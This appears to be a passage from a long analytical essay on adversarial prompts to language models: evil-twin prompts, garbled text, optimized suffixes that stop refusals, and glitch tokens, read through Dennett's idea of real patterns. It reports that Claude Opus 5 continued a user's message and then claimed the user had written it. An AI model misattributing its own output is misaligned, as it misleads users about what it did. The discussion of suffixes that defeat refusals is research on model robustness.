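One original prompt was "Describe the star formation process." GPT-4 guessed from the responses that the prompt was "What leads to the creation of new stars?", which has a distance of 16.3. The twin, which ends in "cation of stars efect", has a distance of 4.4. GPT-4's guess is a fair paraphrase, so the measure must also reflect details such as how a response is worded, and the program chose the twin to do well on this measure. The twin's lower distance therefore doesn't mean that the model understands it better than GPT-4's question.

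The twins aren't complete gibberish either. The twin of "Name two ways to aerate soil" contains "aerate soil", then "két", which is Hungarian for "two", and then "ways". The twin of a prompt about problems that could arise from AI contains "problem", most of a Russian word for "which", the Danish for "will", and "caused". Someone who knew enough languages could work out roughly what these prompts mean.

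Melamed and colleagues gave 100 twins made using the open model Vicuna to other models, and GPT-4 judged how well the replies answered the original prompts. It gave the top mark to 75 of the replies from Google's Gemini Pro, 62 from GPT-4 itself and 36 from Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku. The twins had started out as GPT-4's readable guesses at the original prompts, so words left over from those guesses may largely explain the high marks.

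The strings in *Unnatural language processing* (Kervadec, Franzon and Baroni, 2023) are harder to read. The paper compares human and machine-made prompts for retrieving facts from two small OPT models. To find out which continent a place is in, a person might write "belongs to the continent of" after its name. One machine-made alternative consisted of "Antarctica =" and some word fragments run together. Across all the kinds of fact tested, the larger model got 28.8% of answers right with human prompts and 46.1% with machine-made strings. Each string had to work for up to 1,000 items with different answers, so it probably didn't just trigger one fixed answer. The continent string seems to have conveyed something like "name the continent", although "Antarctica" is an obvious hint.

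Such strings also depend on what the model has learned. When Kervadec and colleagues made strings for untrained copies of the network, accuracy was 0% in nearly all cases.

### What happens when someone changes the string

*Evil twins are not that evil* (Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues, 2024) examines which tokens in a string matter. The researchers made 208 ten-token strings, each of which caused Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights, to continue with a particular phrase. One string contained "autoimmune" and "antibodies" and ended in "they", and Pythia continued it with "attack the body's own tissues."

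About 73% of the strings could lose at least one token without changing the continuation, and those strings lost 2.6 tokens on average. The last token could almost never be removed. It usually led naturally into the continuation, as "they" leads into "attack".

The researchers then replaced each remaining token with each of 10,000 common ones. Some tokens, which they call fillers, had hundreds of unrelated substitutes that left the continuation unchanged. Others, which they call keywords, had only a few, and these tended to be related in meaning, such as "Irish" for "Ireland" or "Iran" for "Tehran".

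Replacing a token in the string sometimes changed the continuation to match. When "Toronto" replaced "Phoenix" in one string, "the largest city in Arizona" became "the largest city in Canada". The content hypothesis predicts this, whereas it would be a strange coincidence if the string were a trigger with no meaningful parts. But only about 3% of the cases the researchers examined changed just one word of the continuation. In those, the replacement token was closer in meaning to the new word than to the old one 59% of the time, which is not much better than chance.

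Cherepanova and Zou (2024), in *Talking Nonsense*, tried the harder task of making 20-token strings that would get chat models to produce an exact sentence from Wikipedia, a news headline or a sentence from an e-mail. With the smaller Vicuna model, this worked for 66% of the Wikipedia sentences and 35% of the e-mail sentences. On average, a string shared only about two tokens with its target, and sharing more did not make success significantly more likely. But many strings for Wikipedia sentences included "wiki", which never appeared in the targets, and one for a sentence about a street in Minneapolis included "Road".

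Removing or replacing one token stopped over 70% of the successful strings from working, and removing the punctuation stopped 97%. A person who understood a sentence would still understand it without the commas. But Cherepanova and Zou counted a string as working only if the model reproduced the target text exactly. In one failed attempt, the target was about a Russian album called *Moskva*, and the model wrote about an album of that name but credited it to the wrong band. A string that counts as a failure can evidently still convey some of the target's content.

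When the target was a random series of tokens, though, fewer than 3% of attempts succeeded. The strings seem to push the model towards sentences it was already fairly likely to write, unlike Morse code, which can spell out nonsense as easily as sense.

Readable text behaves surprisingly like gibberish in these tests. The continuations that Rakotonirina and colleagues used had originally followed fragments of Wikipedia articles. Nearly all of these fragments could also be shortened, losing 61% of their tokens on average without changing the continuation. Shuffling the remaining tokens disrupted the continuation about as much as shuffling the machine-made strings did. However, Melamed and colleagues found that replacing a single token with a marker for an unknown word generally affected the twins more than the original prompts. This fits the idea that the twins have less redundancy than English,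 but it doesn't show whether they have content.

### Answering a question from garbled text

A better test is to ask a model a question that the string was not designed to answer. In *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025) made garbled versions of short passages, choosing ones that two models could turn back into the originals. They followed each with an ordinary question about the passage. Some passages stated facts about invented things, so that the models couldn't answer from memory. Others were simple arithmetic problems.

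For comparison, the researchers also used passages where they had only shuffled the words and inserted some symbols. The table shows the average accuracy of five models, including GPT-4o, that were not used to make the garbled text.

| Task | Ordinary text | Shuffled words with symbols | Garbled text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts about invented things | 98% | 54% | 80% |
| Simple arithmetic | 88% | 27% | 54% |

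The second column shows how well a model can do just by picking out words. Models did much better on garbled text, so that text must have preserved more than a jumble of words.

One of the arithmetic passages shows how this could work. The original is "Carly collected 7 starfish with 5 arms each and one seastar with 14 arms." The garbled version scatters most of these words among scraps of code and irrelevant words such as "dinner". Without the clutter, it reads roughly:

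each and 7 seastar collected one 5 14 starfish with arms

Suppose the question is how many arms the animals have altogether. The words suggest a number of starfish with a certain number of arms each, plus one seastar with some other number of arms. The three numbers can fill those places in six ways, which give only three totals:

- 7 × 5 + 14 = 49, or 5 × 7 + 14 = 49
- 7 × 14 + 5 = 103, or 14 × 7 + 5 = 103
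- 5 × 14 + 7 = 77, or 14 × 5 + 7 = 77

Guessing would give the right answer, 49, a third of the time. A reader could do better by keeping the numbers in order, since 7, 5 and 14 appear in the same order as in the original. Knowing that starfish usually have five arms also rules out 103. A model that answers 49 behaves as we would expect if it took the passage to be about Carly's animals and had the goal of answering the question. If someone changed the 14 to 10, a model that interpreted the passage this way should answer 45.

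Duan and colleagues also trained models on 1,000 garbled instructions paired with readable answers. The largest, a version of Llama 3 with 70 billion weights, then averaged 74.8% on a collection of ordinary tests, compared with 76.0% after training on readable instructions and 62.7% after training with random tokens in place of the instructions. The garbled instructions were therefore nearly as useful for training as the readable ones.

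This doesn't show that models have a secret language. The researchers acknowledge that the garbled text inevitably contains words from the original, and that their results were much worse when they excluded those words. Some models are also known to be able to read damaged text. In *Unnatural Error Correction* (2023), GPT-4 scored about 96% for restoring text in which every word was scrambled, compared with 13% for the open model Falcon-180b.

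### Whether the model translates the gibberish

If a model translated gibberish into an ordinary message, its activations should come to resemble those for the readable version. Duan and colleagues show examples in which the activations for a garbled passage became more like those for the original as the model read the question, especially when it reached the words most relevant to the passage. The model seems to use the question to help work out how the passage's keywords fit together.

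Kervadec and colleagues, by contrast, found that human and machine-made prompts for retrieving facts activated different sets of units. On a scale from 0 to 100, the overlap in active units was 33 to 66 between prompts of the same type, but no more than 26 between human and machine-made prompts. Some units typical of machine-made prompts responded most strongly to computer code and unusual symbols. The researchers don't know how these units help to produce the right answer.

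These results are evidence against the idea that the model internally translates these particular strings into English, but not evidence that the strings lack meaning for the model. Two prompts could convey the same request through different internal processes, just as Dennett's robots Ruth and Sally act alike by different methods. To show that they do, we would need behavioural evidence, such as correct answers to new questions.

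### Content, triggers and mixtures

The passages made by Duan and colleagues compress their content as a telegram does. Much of the grammar is missing, but enough words remain for a reader to reconstruct the message and use it. The passages also contain clutter, which makes them look more mysterious than they are.

The evil twins and the strings for particular continuations are partly meaningful to the model. Their keywords set the topic, and the last token often determines how the continuation starts. Beliefs and goals can explain why a model writes about Phoenix after a string that mentions Phoenix, but not why removing a bracket should stop it. The fact-retrieval strings are probably partly meaningful too, although it is less clear how much of their effect comes from recognisable words.

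A prompt that people can read may also work for reasons unrelated to its apparent meaning. *Spurious Prompts* (Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues, 2026) describes readable instructions, about matters such as tone or ritual, that improved a model's answers to unrelated questions. The largest model tested averaged 73.2% accuracy across seven sets of questions with these prompts, compared with 68.0% with prompts that another program had tailored to each set. Other unrelated prompts made models favour the first answer in a list, but the researchers had based those prompts on themes of coming first, so their meaning may have mattered.

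Adversarial suffixes look most like triggers. In *FlipJev*, Liu, Wang and Xiao (2026) found that common forms of inserted instruction never changed a commercial classifier's correct answers, but optimized suffixes often did, even on new documents and tasks. This suggests that the suffixes act as fixed word patterns, not as instructions. The results on attention and the refusal direction in chat models also suggest this.

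The evidence about chat models is less direct, because the studies of harmless tasks didn't test whether a suffix that stops a refusal carries a message. Some suffixes may mix gibberish with meaningful text, since Rakotonirina and colleagues mention earlier work that found fragments of instructions in several languages in attack strings. If a suffix has content, a model should be able to answer new questions about that content, as it can about Carly's starfish when given the garbled passage. Without such evidence, there is little reason to think the gibberish gives a chatbot anything like Smith's craving.

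## Glitch tokens and the gap between vocabulary and training

An adversarial suffix might carry a message in how its parts combine, but the model receives a glitch token as a single unit, and nobody had to construct it through a search. Researchers have a well-supported account of where glitch tokens come from. It explains the model's failure to repeat a glitch token much better than it explains what the model writes instead.

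### How the tokens came to light

Rumbelow and Watkins came across the tokens in early 2023 while checking what each of their clusters of related tokens was about. They looked up the token nearest the centre of each cluster, which should be typical of the cluster, such as a colour in a cluster of colours. But the same few odd strings kept turning up nearest the centres of unrelated clusters, usually without belonging to them.

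Many of the glitch tokens were among the closest to the centroid, the average of all the embeddings in the vocabulary. Rumbelow and Watkins had first hypothesized that these tokens had the shortest embeddings, those nearest the point where every number is zero. In GPT-J, an open model that uses GPT-2's vocabulary, " SolidGoldMagikarp" was the fifth closest to the centroid. The 28 closest tokens were all at almost the same distance, from 0.0618 to 0.0642, as if training had done little to tell them apart. But closeness to the centroid alone doesn't identify a glitch token. In the largest version of GPT-2, the odd tokens tended to be as far from the centroid as possible, and Rumbelow and Watkins had no good explanation for why they gathered near it in other models.

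To find more glitch tokens, Rumbelow and Watkins asked an early instruction-following version of GPT-3 to repeat every token in the vocabulary. It failed on a few thousand, and ChatGPT could repeat all but 374 of those. They attributed 241 of the 374 to mere confusion, as when ChatGPT repeated "ysics" as "physics", and called the other 133 "truly weird".

### What GPT-3 wrote instead

Some of GPT-3's replies sounded evasive, such as "I can't hear you." Others replaced the token with a different word. GPT-3 returned "dog" for " DevOnline" and "SpaceEngineers", another glitch token, for "EStreamFrame". When asked to repeat "StreamerBot", it replied "You're a jerk." For " guiActiveUn", it answered "You are not a robot" and "You are a banana" about equally often.

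Rumbelow and Watkins asked GPT-3 to repeat each token using 12 wordings of the request, and only two tokens produced the same reply to all of them. For the others, GPT-3's trouble repeating the token was much more consistent than what it wrote instead. If it had been avoiding a word it disliked, its replies should have had roughly the same content under any wording. Even so, the behaviour is hard to describe without mentioning motives. Rumbelow and Watkins call one group of replies an "evasion strategy" and write that GPT-3 is "weirdly obsessed" with the string " newcom".

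GPT-3's insults varied even when the prompt stayed the same. Rumbelow and Watkins had set the temperature to 0, so the program always picked the highest-scoring next token and should have given the same reply each time. Yet the prompt that produced "You're a jerk" often produced "I don't know what you're talking about" on the next attempt. The researchers guess that several replies had nearly equal scores, so tiny rounding errors could change which one was chosen. If they are right, rounding errors rather than hostility determined whether GPT-3 produced the insult.

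### How a username becomes a token

In a follow-up post, *SolidGoldMagikarp III: Glitch token archaeology* (2023), the two researchers traced many of the strings to their sources. SolidGoldMagikarp and TheNitromeFan were usernames on a Reddit forum whose members count upwards together, one number per post. Others came from computer games or, like "BuyableInstoreAndOnline", from the code behind online shops.

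Such strings can enter a vocabulary because developers build it before they train the model, often from different text. The usual method, byte-pair encoding, starts with the bytes that encode individual characters. It counts how often each adjacent pair occurs in a body of text and joins the most common pair into a new token. It then repeats the process, treating each new token as one item, until the vocabulary reaches the size the developers want.

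Suppose the text contains "cat" ten times, "car" six times, "zoo" three times and the username "zog" eight times.

| Round | Commonest pair | Runner-up | New token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | c + a (16 times) | z + o (11) | ca |
| 2 | z + o (11) | ca + t (10) | zo |
| 3 | ca + t (10) | zo + g (8) | cat |
| 4 | zo + g (8) | ca + r (6) | zog |

If the developers stop here, the username has its own token, while the ordinary word "car" is split into "ca" and "r". The procedure considers only how often characters occur together, so the username of somebody who posts thousands of times on one forum can get its own token before a dictionary word does.

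The developers then train the model on a different and much larger body of text, which leaves out the forum where zog posts, so the token "zog" never appears. At each step, training adjusts the embeddings of the tokens in the current text. The embedding of "zog" therefore keeps its random starting values, except that many models use weight decay, which makes weights slightly smaller at every step. If weight decay took off 0.01% each time, an unused embedding would shrink to 0.7% of its original size after 50,000 steps.

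The other half of the problem is in the last layer, which holds a second list of numbers for each token and uses it to score how likely that token is to come next. (Some models use a single list for both purposes.) Each training step raises the score of the correct next token and lowers the others. Since "zog" is never the correct token, training only lowers its score.

When a user later types "zog" and asks the model to repeat it, the model receives numbers that training has never connected with anything, and the only right answer is a token that training has consistently made less likely. Rumbelow and Watkins called such tokens "unspeakable". A model can fail to repeat one without having any aversion to the word.

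### Finding under-trained tokens from the weights

If this explanation is correct, the weights should show which tokens will cause trouble before anyone types them. Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, tested this on a wide range of open models. For most of them, they looked for tokens with unusually short embeddings. For models that use one list for both reading and scoring, they relied on the fact that training pushes all unused tokens in a similar direction. They averaged the lists of some tokens known to be unused, such as placeholders, and measured how far each token's list t pointed away from that average u:

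distance = 1 − (t · u) ÷ (length of t × length of u)

A token whose vector points in the same direction as those of the unused tokens has a distance of zero. The researchers took the most suspicious 2% of each vocabulary and tried to make the model produce each token, using repetitive prompts that make a normal token very likely. They counted a token as confirmed if its probability stayed below 1% on every prompt.

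The best check on the method came from OLMo, a model whose developers have counted how often each token occurs in its training text. Across the whole range of frequencies, the rarer a token was in that text, the more suspicious it looked. When Land and Bartolo ran the prompts on nearly the entire vocabulary, the most suspicious 2% of tokens included 92% of those that failed.

The prompts typically confirmed between 5% and 50% of the flagged tokens, or 0.1% to 1% of the whole vocabulary. The share reached 83% in one version of Qwen 1.5 (2,450 of 2,966) but was only 0.5% in AI21's Jamba (6 of 1,280). The method flags 2% of a vocabulary however few bad tokens there are, so a low share doesn't mean that it failed.

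Comparing models with related vocabularies gives better evidence about the cause:

| Model | Origin of the vocabulary | Confirmed tokens among those tested |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (0.4 billion weights) | Made for GPT-2 | 49 of 999 |
| GPT-J (6 billion) | Taken over from GPT-2 | 200 of 999 |
| GPT-NeoX (20 billion) | Made from the model's own training text | 10 of 993 |
| OLMo 1.7 (7 billion) | Taken over from GPT-NeoX | 178 of 993 |

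In both pairs, under-trained tokens were much more common when developers reused a vocabulary but trained the model on different text. These models also differ in other ways, but Pythia, which shares GPT-NeoX's vocabulary and training text, had only 14 confirmed under-trained tokens. " SolidGoldMagikarp" passed in GPT-2 and failed in GPT-J. Whether a string is a glitch token therefore depends on the text a particular model was trained on.

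Very little text can be enough to create a token. The developers of StarCoder2, a code-writing model, published the text used to build its vocabulary. Land and Bartolo traced several long tokens to a single document in it, which repeats a piece of mock Latin to show how long a Java variable name can be. Byte-pair encoding also builds longer tokens by joining shorter ones, and it keeps the shorter ones in the vocabulary. For example, " TheNitrome" is left over from building " TheNitromeFan". Such a leftover can be rare even when the complete token is common.

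Land and Bartolo also tried tokens of this kind on private models. All the OpenAI models older than GPT-4o mishandled many of them. Sometimes a model produced a different string and then couldn't tell it apart from the one the user had typed. The error carries over into later answers, a little like that of the cook who misreads "tsp" as "tbsp", so there is more reason to call this a false belief than there was with GoogLeNet's single label.

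### When a sixth of the vocabulary fails

Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) report far higher numbers in *GlitchPatch*. They asked ten open models to repeat each item in their vocabularies, spell it and count its characters, and called an item a glitch token if the model failed any of the three tasks. By this definition, glitch tokens make up 17.2% of the vocabulary (22,026 tokens) in the 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1 and 11.9% in Qwen3.8-27B. Land and Bartolo had confirmed 556 in Llama 3, the previous version, which has a vocabulary of the same size.

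Most of this difference probably comes from the definition. Spelling a token and counting its characters require information about its letters, which the model does not receive directly. It must learn this indirectly, for instance from texts that spell words out, so a token can be common in training and still fail these tasks. About a quarter of Llama 3.1's glitch tokens failed only the counting task.

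Even the repetition task is stricter than Land and Bartolo's check. If a model gives the right token a probability of 40% and a wrong one 45%, it will write the wrong one and fail, though 40% is far above Land and Bartolo's 1% threshold for calling a token under-trained. Llama 3.1 failed to repeat 11,733 tokens correctly, or 9% of its vocabulary. Many of them may resemble "ysics", which ChatGPT completed to a familiar word. Tang and colleagues reply that at least 80% of each vocabulary passes the counting task, so the failures depend on the particular tokens and not just on a general weakness at counting. That seems right, but it doesn't show that those tokens were rare in training.

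They also found a way to repair glitch tokens without changing the model. In the toy example, it would mean giving the model "zo" and "g" in place of "zog", so that the same text is split into familiar pieces. Deleting the rule that joins the pieces causes new errors, because longer tokens may depend on it. Qwen's tokenizer builds "Infrastructure" out of the glitch token "rastructure", and without that rule the word splits into three pieces, which the model handles badly. Tang and colleagues therefore left the rules alone and had a program choose a substitute for each glitch token by testing up to eight ways of splitting it. This repaired 85% of glitch tokens on average, ranging from 80.5% to 91.0% across the ten models.

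Splitting a token makes it easier to spell and count whether or not it was under-trained, but the results suggest that this doesn't fully explain the repairs. Among tokens that failed the repetition task, the average repair rate was still 82%. In three of the models, Tang and colleagues also tried splitting every glitch token into characters or bytes, which repaired only about half of them, compared with 85% to 89% for the chosen substitutes. The substitutes also raised average accuracy from 45.2% to 67.8% on practical tasks such as copying text and answering questions about a named thing, which suggests that the model often had the ability to do the task but the token interfered with it.

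### Reports about GPT-5, GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5

Tang and colleagues say that glitch tokens persist in GPT-5, GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5, citing one report for each model. Only the GPT-5 report, Finke's *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data* (2025), clearly supports the claim. Finke asked GPT-5 to repeat the Abkhaz word for "population", and the model replied with a Malayalam word meaning "people".

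GPT-5 therefore seems to have learned roughly what the token means but not how to write it, which would be surprising if the token had never appeared in its training data. Finke had picked out suspicious tokens using gpt-oss, a model whose weights OpenAI has released. Its vocabulary extends the one used for GPT-4o, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss* model card. Many of the suspicious tokens are phrases from Chinese gambling and adult websites. GPT-5 could translate only some of them, while Claude 4 translated them all. They also had unusually long embeddings, whereas the account of unused tokens predicts short ones. A commenter on Finke's post warns that several things affect an embedding's length, so it is weak evidence by itself. Still, rare tokens may well behave differently from tokens that never occur.

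The source cited for GPT-6 is a bug report on OpenAI's developer forum about a reply that repeated tokens endlessly. Language models can also loop on ordinary text, so a loop alone does not show that a vocabulary item caused it.

In *Opus 5 Glitch Text* (2026), Hruss found that a short, unfinished message could make Claude Opus 5 write the rest of the user's message instead of a reply. Unlike a glitch token, the message consisted of common English words and a dash. *What Claude Saw Below* also describes a prompt that implies more text will follow and then breaks off. *I sent Claude Opus 5 "- – -"* (2026), a blog post by Austin's Nerdy Things about 649 trials with punctuation, takes up another user's suggestion that the model treats the user's turn as unfinished.

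This behaviour is strange, but it makes much better sense than an insult in reply to "StreamerBot". When the message announced a proof or a story, the model wrote one. When Hruss asked it afterwards why it had written the text, it consistently claimed that the text came from the user. A single false belief, that the user was still writing, would explain all of this. A design-stance explanation is also available, which is that the model learned to continue text before it learned to answer questions. On either explanation, the words of the prompt affect the model in the normal way, and no glitch token is involved.

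### Reading a character into " petertodd"

The glitch token " petertodd", the username of a Bitcoin developer, has tempted people more than any other to see a mind at work. When Rumbelow and Watkins told GPT-3 to repeat it "immediately", the model spelled out, letter by letter, "nothing is fair in this world of madness!" Watkins's *The ' petertodd' phenomenon* (2023) and *' petertodd''s last stand* (2024) collect many more outputs, in which GPT-3 often describes " petertodd" as a villain or a dark force, and another glitch token, " Leilan", as a goddess.

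GPT-3 writes all sorts of things when it can't repeat a word, and reading only the most striking output can make it seem like a tormented speaker. A reviewer of the Rumbelow and Watkins post on the forum LessWrong quoted the line about madness and wrote that here "the mask slips", giving a glimpse of something odd underneath. But the same kind of request also made GPT-3 spell out "nuts and balls", "nuts and barks" and "nutman", which don't suggest a sinister character.

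Even if the dark theme is consistent, it need not come from a character inside GPT-3. A novelist can give every villain the same surname without having a villain's personality. At most, the outputs could support the claim that GPT-3 associates " petertodd" with menace, which would help predict what the model writes in new stories. To establish this, researchers would have to fix the list of themes in advance, collect every output, have people rate them without knowing which token was in the prompt, and compare " petertodd" with other glitch tokens and with invented names.

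The training-data account explains why GPT-3 couldn't repeat the token, but it does little to explain why there was a theme. If the token had never appeared in training, its embedding would hold no information about villains or Bitcoin, and any theme would have to come from the prompt or from chance. A stable theme would suggest that the token appeared at least occasionally in GPT-3's training text. There are two hints that it did. A colleague of Rumbelow and Watkins concluded that GPT had been trained on Peter Todd's website, and " petertodd" isn't among the 50 tokens closest to the centroid in GPT-J, although GPT-J was trained on different text from GPT-3.

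The name may have appeared in GPT-3's training text mostly in angry arguments about Bitcoin, and GPT-3 may have learned its tone from them, much as GPT-5 seems to have learned what an Abkhaz word is about without learning to write it. This explanation is more sensible than a hidden character, but so far it too has only been fitted to the outputs. Testing it would require a search of the training text, which OpenAI has not published, and new experiments on GPT-3 models that OpenAI has since withdrawn.

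## Whether adversarial failures are noise or malfunction

A language model that answers "distribute" when asked to repeat " SolidGoldMagikarp" will repeat almost any ordinary word correctly, so "it does what its users ask" is a good description of the model, with some exceptions. Anyone who wants to keep the description has to decide how to treat the exceptions. They may be noise, with no pattern worth describing, or they may be malfunctions, meaning departures from what people built the system to do or what training selected it to do.

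Noise and malfunction can each occur without the other. A clock that loses exactly four minutes a day is malfunctioning, but its errors are so regular that anyone can correct for them. A working roulette wheel produces noise, because its numbers are supposed to be random.

### Bar codes with stray dots

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) uses six small pictures, which he calls frames, to explain what he means by a pattern. A program printed each frame as ten rows of ninety dots, alternating ten black with ten white to make five black bars. It also changed some of the dots at random. In frame D the bars are almost perfect. Frames A and C have 25% noise, and frame F has so much that nobody can see any bars.

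A bit map describes a frame by giving the colour of every dot in turn, which takes 900 bits (a bit is one yes-or-no answer). Frame D takes fewer bits if you describe the bars and then list the dots that break the rule. Describing frame F this way would usually take slightly more bits than the bit map. Dennett borrows the mathematician Gregory Chaitin's idea that a series is random if nothing shorter than the full list will reproduce it. He concludes that a pattern is real if some description is shorter than the bit map, "whether or not anyone can concoct it".

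Listing exceptions one by one soon takes too many bits. Picking out one dot among 900 takes about 10 bits, so nine wrong dots take 90. If a quarter of the dots are wrong, the 225 exceptions take 2,250 bits, far more than the bit map's 900. A better code can still make the bars useful for describing frames A and C. In *Real patterns and indispensability*, Suñé and Martínez describe a method from information theory that splits a description into a model and a noisy remainder. Here the model would be "bars, with 225 dots wrong", and the remainder would be a number giving the frame's place in a list of all the frames that fit the model. That number takes about 725 bits, so the bars still shorten the description if the model takes fewer than 175.

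A frame can also look like bars with noise even if no rule for printing bars produced it. Dennett made another set of frames by scattering black dots around five centres. He then repeatedly picked three neighbouring dots at random and gave them all the colour of the majority, until fairly sharp edges appeared. So calling some dots noise doesn't imply that something disturbed a cleaner process. Similarly, training a neural network slightly adjusts a huge number of weights, and doesn't necessarily produce a clean rule for refusing requests or naming animals.

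### Two patterns in the same data

Dennett next imagines two people, Jones and Brown, betting on the next dot in a noisy series. Jones uses a simple pattern and accepts that he will often be wrong. Brown has found some regularity in what Jones treats as noise, so he is wrong less often, perhaps only 5% of the time, but calculating each bet takes him much more work. Brown may claim that only his pattern is real. Jones can reply that he is getting just as rich, because his simpler method lets him place more bets at good odds, and that nobody could make money for long by betting on an illusion.

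Brown's pattern adds to Jones's without contradicting it, but Dennett thinks that conflicting patterns can both be real too. Suppose Jones and Brown each have an account of what a woman called Ella believes and wants. The accounts mostly agree, but Brown predicts that she will kill herself and Jones predicts that she won't. If she does, that doesn't prove Brown's account true, since Jones may have been right in other disagreements, such as whether she would order steak or lobster. If neither man can use his wrong predictions to improve his account, no further fact decides between them. They would also disagree about which of her actions were noise.

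*Real Patterns* allows that some accounts are wrong, such as one that needs a string of far-fetched beliefs to explain each new failure. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), a mathematical treatment of what it means to treat a system as an agent, also holds that the same system can generally be interpreted as an agent in many ways. The Ella example is harder to accept than the bets on dots because it requires both accounts to keep doing equally well however much anyone learns about her. Dennett claims only that this could happen, not that it usually does.

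### What an exception costs

The same accounting works for a chatbot, shown here with invented figures. Suppose someone has recorded a chatbot's responses to 10,000 inputs and wants to describe them to a person who already has the inputs. If each response is one of about 1,000 possibilities, stating it takes 10 bits, and the full list takes 100,000 bits.

Now suppose that a description of the chatbot's goals takes 1,000 bits and predicts one response to each input. Every exception costs about 13 bits to locate among the 10,000 inputs and 10 bits to state, or 23 in all. With n exceptions, the total is

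1,000 + 23 × n bits

Five exceptions bring the total to 1,115 bits, about 1% of the full list, so they are a poor reason to give up the description. The description stops saving bits at about 4,300 exceptions, when the total reaches the full list's 100,000 bits.

The exact limit depends on how the exceptions are encoded. A single bit beside every response could mark whether it is an exception. These marks would add 10,000 bits, but each exception would then take only 10 more, and the description would be shorter than the full list until there were 8,900 exceptions. The limit is that high because being right 11% of the time is far better than chance when there are 1,000 possible answers. Goals also rarely single out one response. If they leave six options, it takes another 2.6 bits per response to say which one the chatbot gave, and the total with five exceptions rises to about 27,000 bits,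 which is still only about a quarter of the full list.

### Who chooses the inputs

The source of the inputs also affects whether a description saves anything. In the second row of this table, half the inputs carry an adversarial suffix that works 95% of the time. In the last row, an adversary has altered every input and succeeds 99% of the time.

| Source of the 10,000 inputs | Exceptions | Goal description plus exceptions | Full list |
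|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary use | 5 | 1,115 bits | 100,000 bits |
| Half with an adversarial suffix | 4,750 | 110,250 bits | 100,000 bits |
| All altered by an adversary | 9,900 | 228,700 bits | 100,000 bits |

The chatbot has the same weights in every row. With the more efficient code, the total in the second row would fall to 58,500 bits and the goal description would be worth keeping, but the total in the last row would still be 110,000. How well the description fits therefore depends on which inputs we count. Adversarial pictures are easy to make but rarely turn up in ordinary albums. Ordinary use can also change. If somebody publishes a working suffix, people who could never have found one themselves can paste it into their messages.

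The philosopher McAllister (2026), in *Is Any Pattern Nonreal?*, uses a similar point to argue against identifying real patterns by how much they compress data. He argues that any data set can be split into a pattern and a remainder in infinitely many ways. Oceanographers, for example, find several patterns in the same sea-level measurements, including a bulge at the equator from the Earth's rotation, large hills and valleys from uneven gravity, and smaller variations from tides, currents and wind. Suppose the pattern left by one cause compresses some data best. An experimenter could change only the other causes until an unrelated pattern compressed the data better, even though the original cause was acting exactly as before.

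An adversary does much the same to a chatbot. McAllister also argues that when a pattern fits new data less well than old data, we learn only that the new data contain more noise. On this view, the increase from 5 exceptions to 9,900 doesn't show that the goal description was never any good. That seems right, but he then concludes that all patterns in data have an equal claim to be real, which is too generous here because it would give a useful description of a chatbot no better claim than one that saves nothing. Once the inputs are fixed, whether a description saves anything on them is a matter of fact.

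In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) use Bayes' rule to calculate the probability that a system is an agent or a device from its behaviour alone. They describe a device by the output it gives for each input and an agent by the function it optimises, and illustrate the method with the paths of an object in a simple grid world. The result also depends on the inputs, because the method uses only recorded behaviour. Given a record of successful attacks, it might well assign a higher probability to "device" for a system that looks like an agent in ordinary use.

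### The case for noise

The argument that the failures are noise runs as follows:

1. A description in terms of goals captures a real pattern if it is shorter than the full list, even after the cost of its exceptions.
2. On the inputs that people normally give these systems, there are few exceptions.
3. No description of the exceptions is worth having beyond a list of them.
4. So the exceptions are noise in a real pattern.

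The word "worth" is needed because there is nearly always some description. Even the stray dots in Dennett's frames were pseudo-random, so anyone with the short program that generated them could reproduce every one. Similarly, GoogLeNet's weights determine its answer to every picture, including the altered panda.

If a system's users have no reason to attack it, it may be enough that exceptions are rare in ordinary use. The claim that the exceptions have no pattern worth describing is much weaker. If adversarial failures were noise, nobody could bet successfully on the next one, but an attacker can, just as Brown can when he knows Jones is going to lose.

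Transfer gives another reason to doubt that image failures are noise. Ilyas and colleagues trained a network on perturbed pictures and found that it could label ordinary ones, so the perturbations contained information about ordinary photographs. Nakkiran's perturbations are better candidates for noise, since they hardly ever fooled any network except the one he made them for. They may be noise to someone studying photographs of animals, but they are still informative to someone trying to predict that network.

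Adversarial suffixes transfer poorly between many models, yet a suffix made for one request often works on other requests to the same model. GPT-3 had trouble with the same glitch tokens under many wordings of the request, so the failure itself is not noise. One of the replies, the insult "You're a jerk", is the best candidate for noise among all these cases, because the same prompt often produced a different reply on the next attempt.

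Treating the failures as noise can still be sensible. Dennett points out that the choice between a simple pattern and an accurate one depends partly on how dangerous errors are and how much effort one can spend avoiding them. A bookshop that uses a chatbot to recommend novels can tolerate five bad answers in 10,000. A bank that uses one to approve payments can't rely on that error rate, because a thief will trigger errors deliberately.

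### The case for malfunction

The argument for malfunction is about the system's job, so the number of failures doesn't matter:

1. People built the system, or training selected it, to do a certain job.
2. The job covers inputs of this kind.
3. The system doesn't do the job on this input.
4. A system malfunctions when it fails to do its job on an input that the job covers.
5. So the system is malfunctioning.

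"Built" and "selected" imply different standards of error, because a designer's purpose can differ from a training objective. GoogLeNet fails its designers' purpose when it labels the altered panda a gibbon, but training only selected weights that gave the right labels to the training pictures. If photographs of gibbons share a faint texture and the static added to the panda contains it, the network is using the kind of clue that training rewarded. Similarly, a smoke alarm set off by burnt toast is working as designed, even though there is no fire.

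Dennett uses an example to distinguish bad design from breakdown. In the Game of Life, the cells of a grid switch on and off according to one simple rule. A big enough arrangement of cells could work as a computer that plays chess, and an observer could predict its next move by asking what a good player would do. The prediction might fail because the chess program plays badly, or because stray cells drift into the computer and break it. An adversarial picture is more like a position that the program plays badly. The static changes only the input, so although it may resemble the stray cells, it does not break the network. Given the original photograph again, GoogLeNet will label it "panda" as before.

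Training can also produce behaviour that it did not reward. Training rewarded Nakkiran's large network for reproducing wrong labels, and its fragility was a side effect. Vulnerability to adversarial suffixes may also be a side effect. Safety training rewards a model for refusing harmful requests, but many sets of weights would refuse the requests used in training and differ in how they respond when a suffix is added. If the training examples contained no such suffixes, training did not select for either refusal or compliance when one is present. The developers certainly wanted the model to refuse, so compliance is a malfunction by their purpose, but not clearly one by the training objective.

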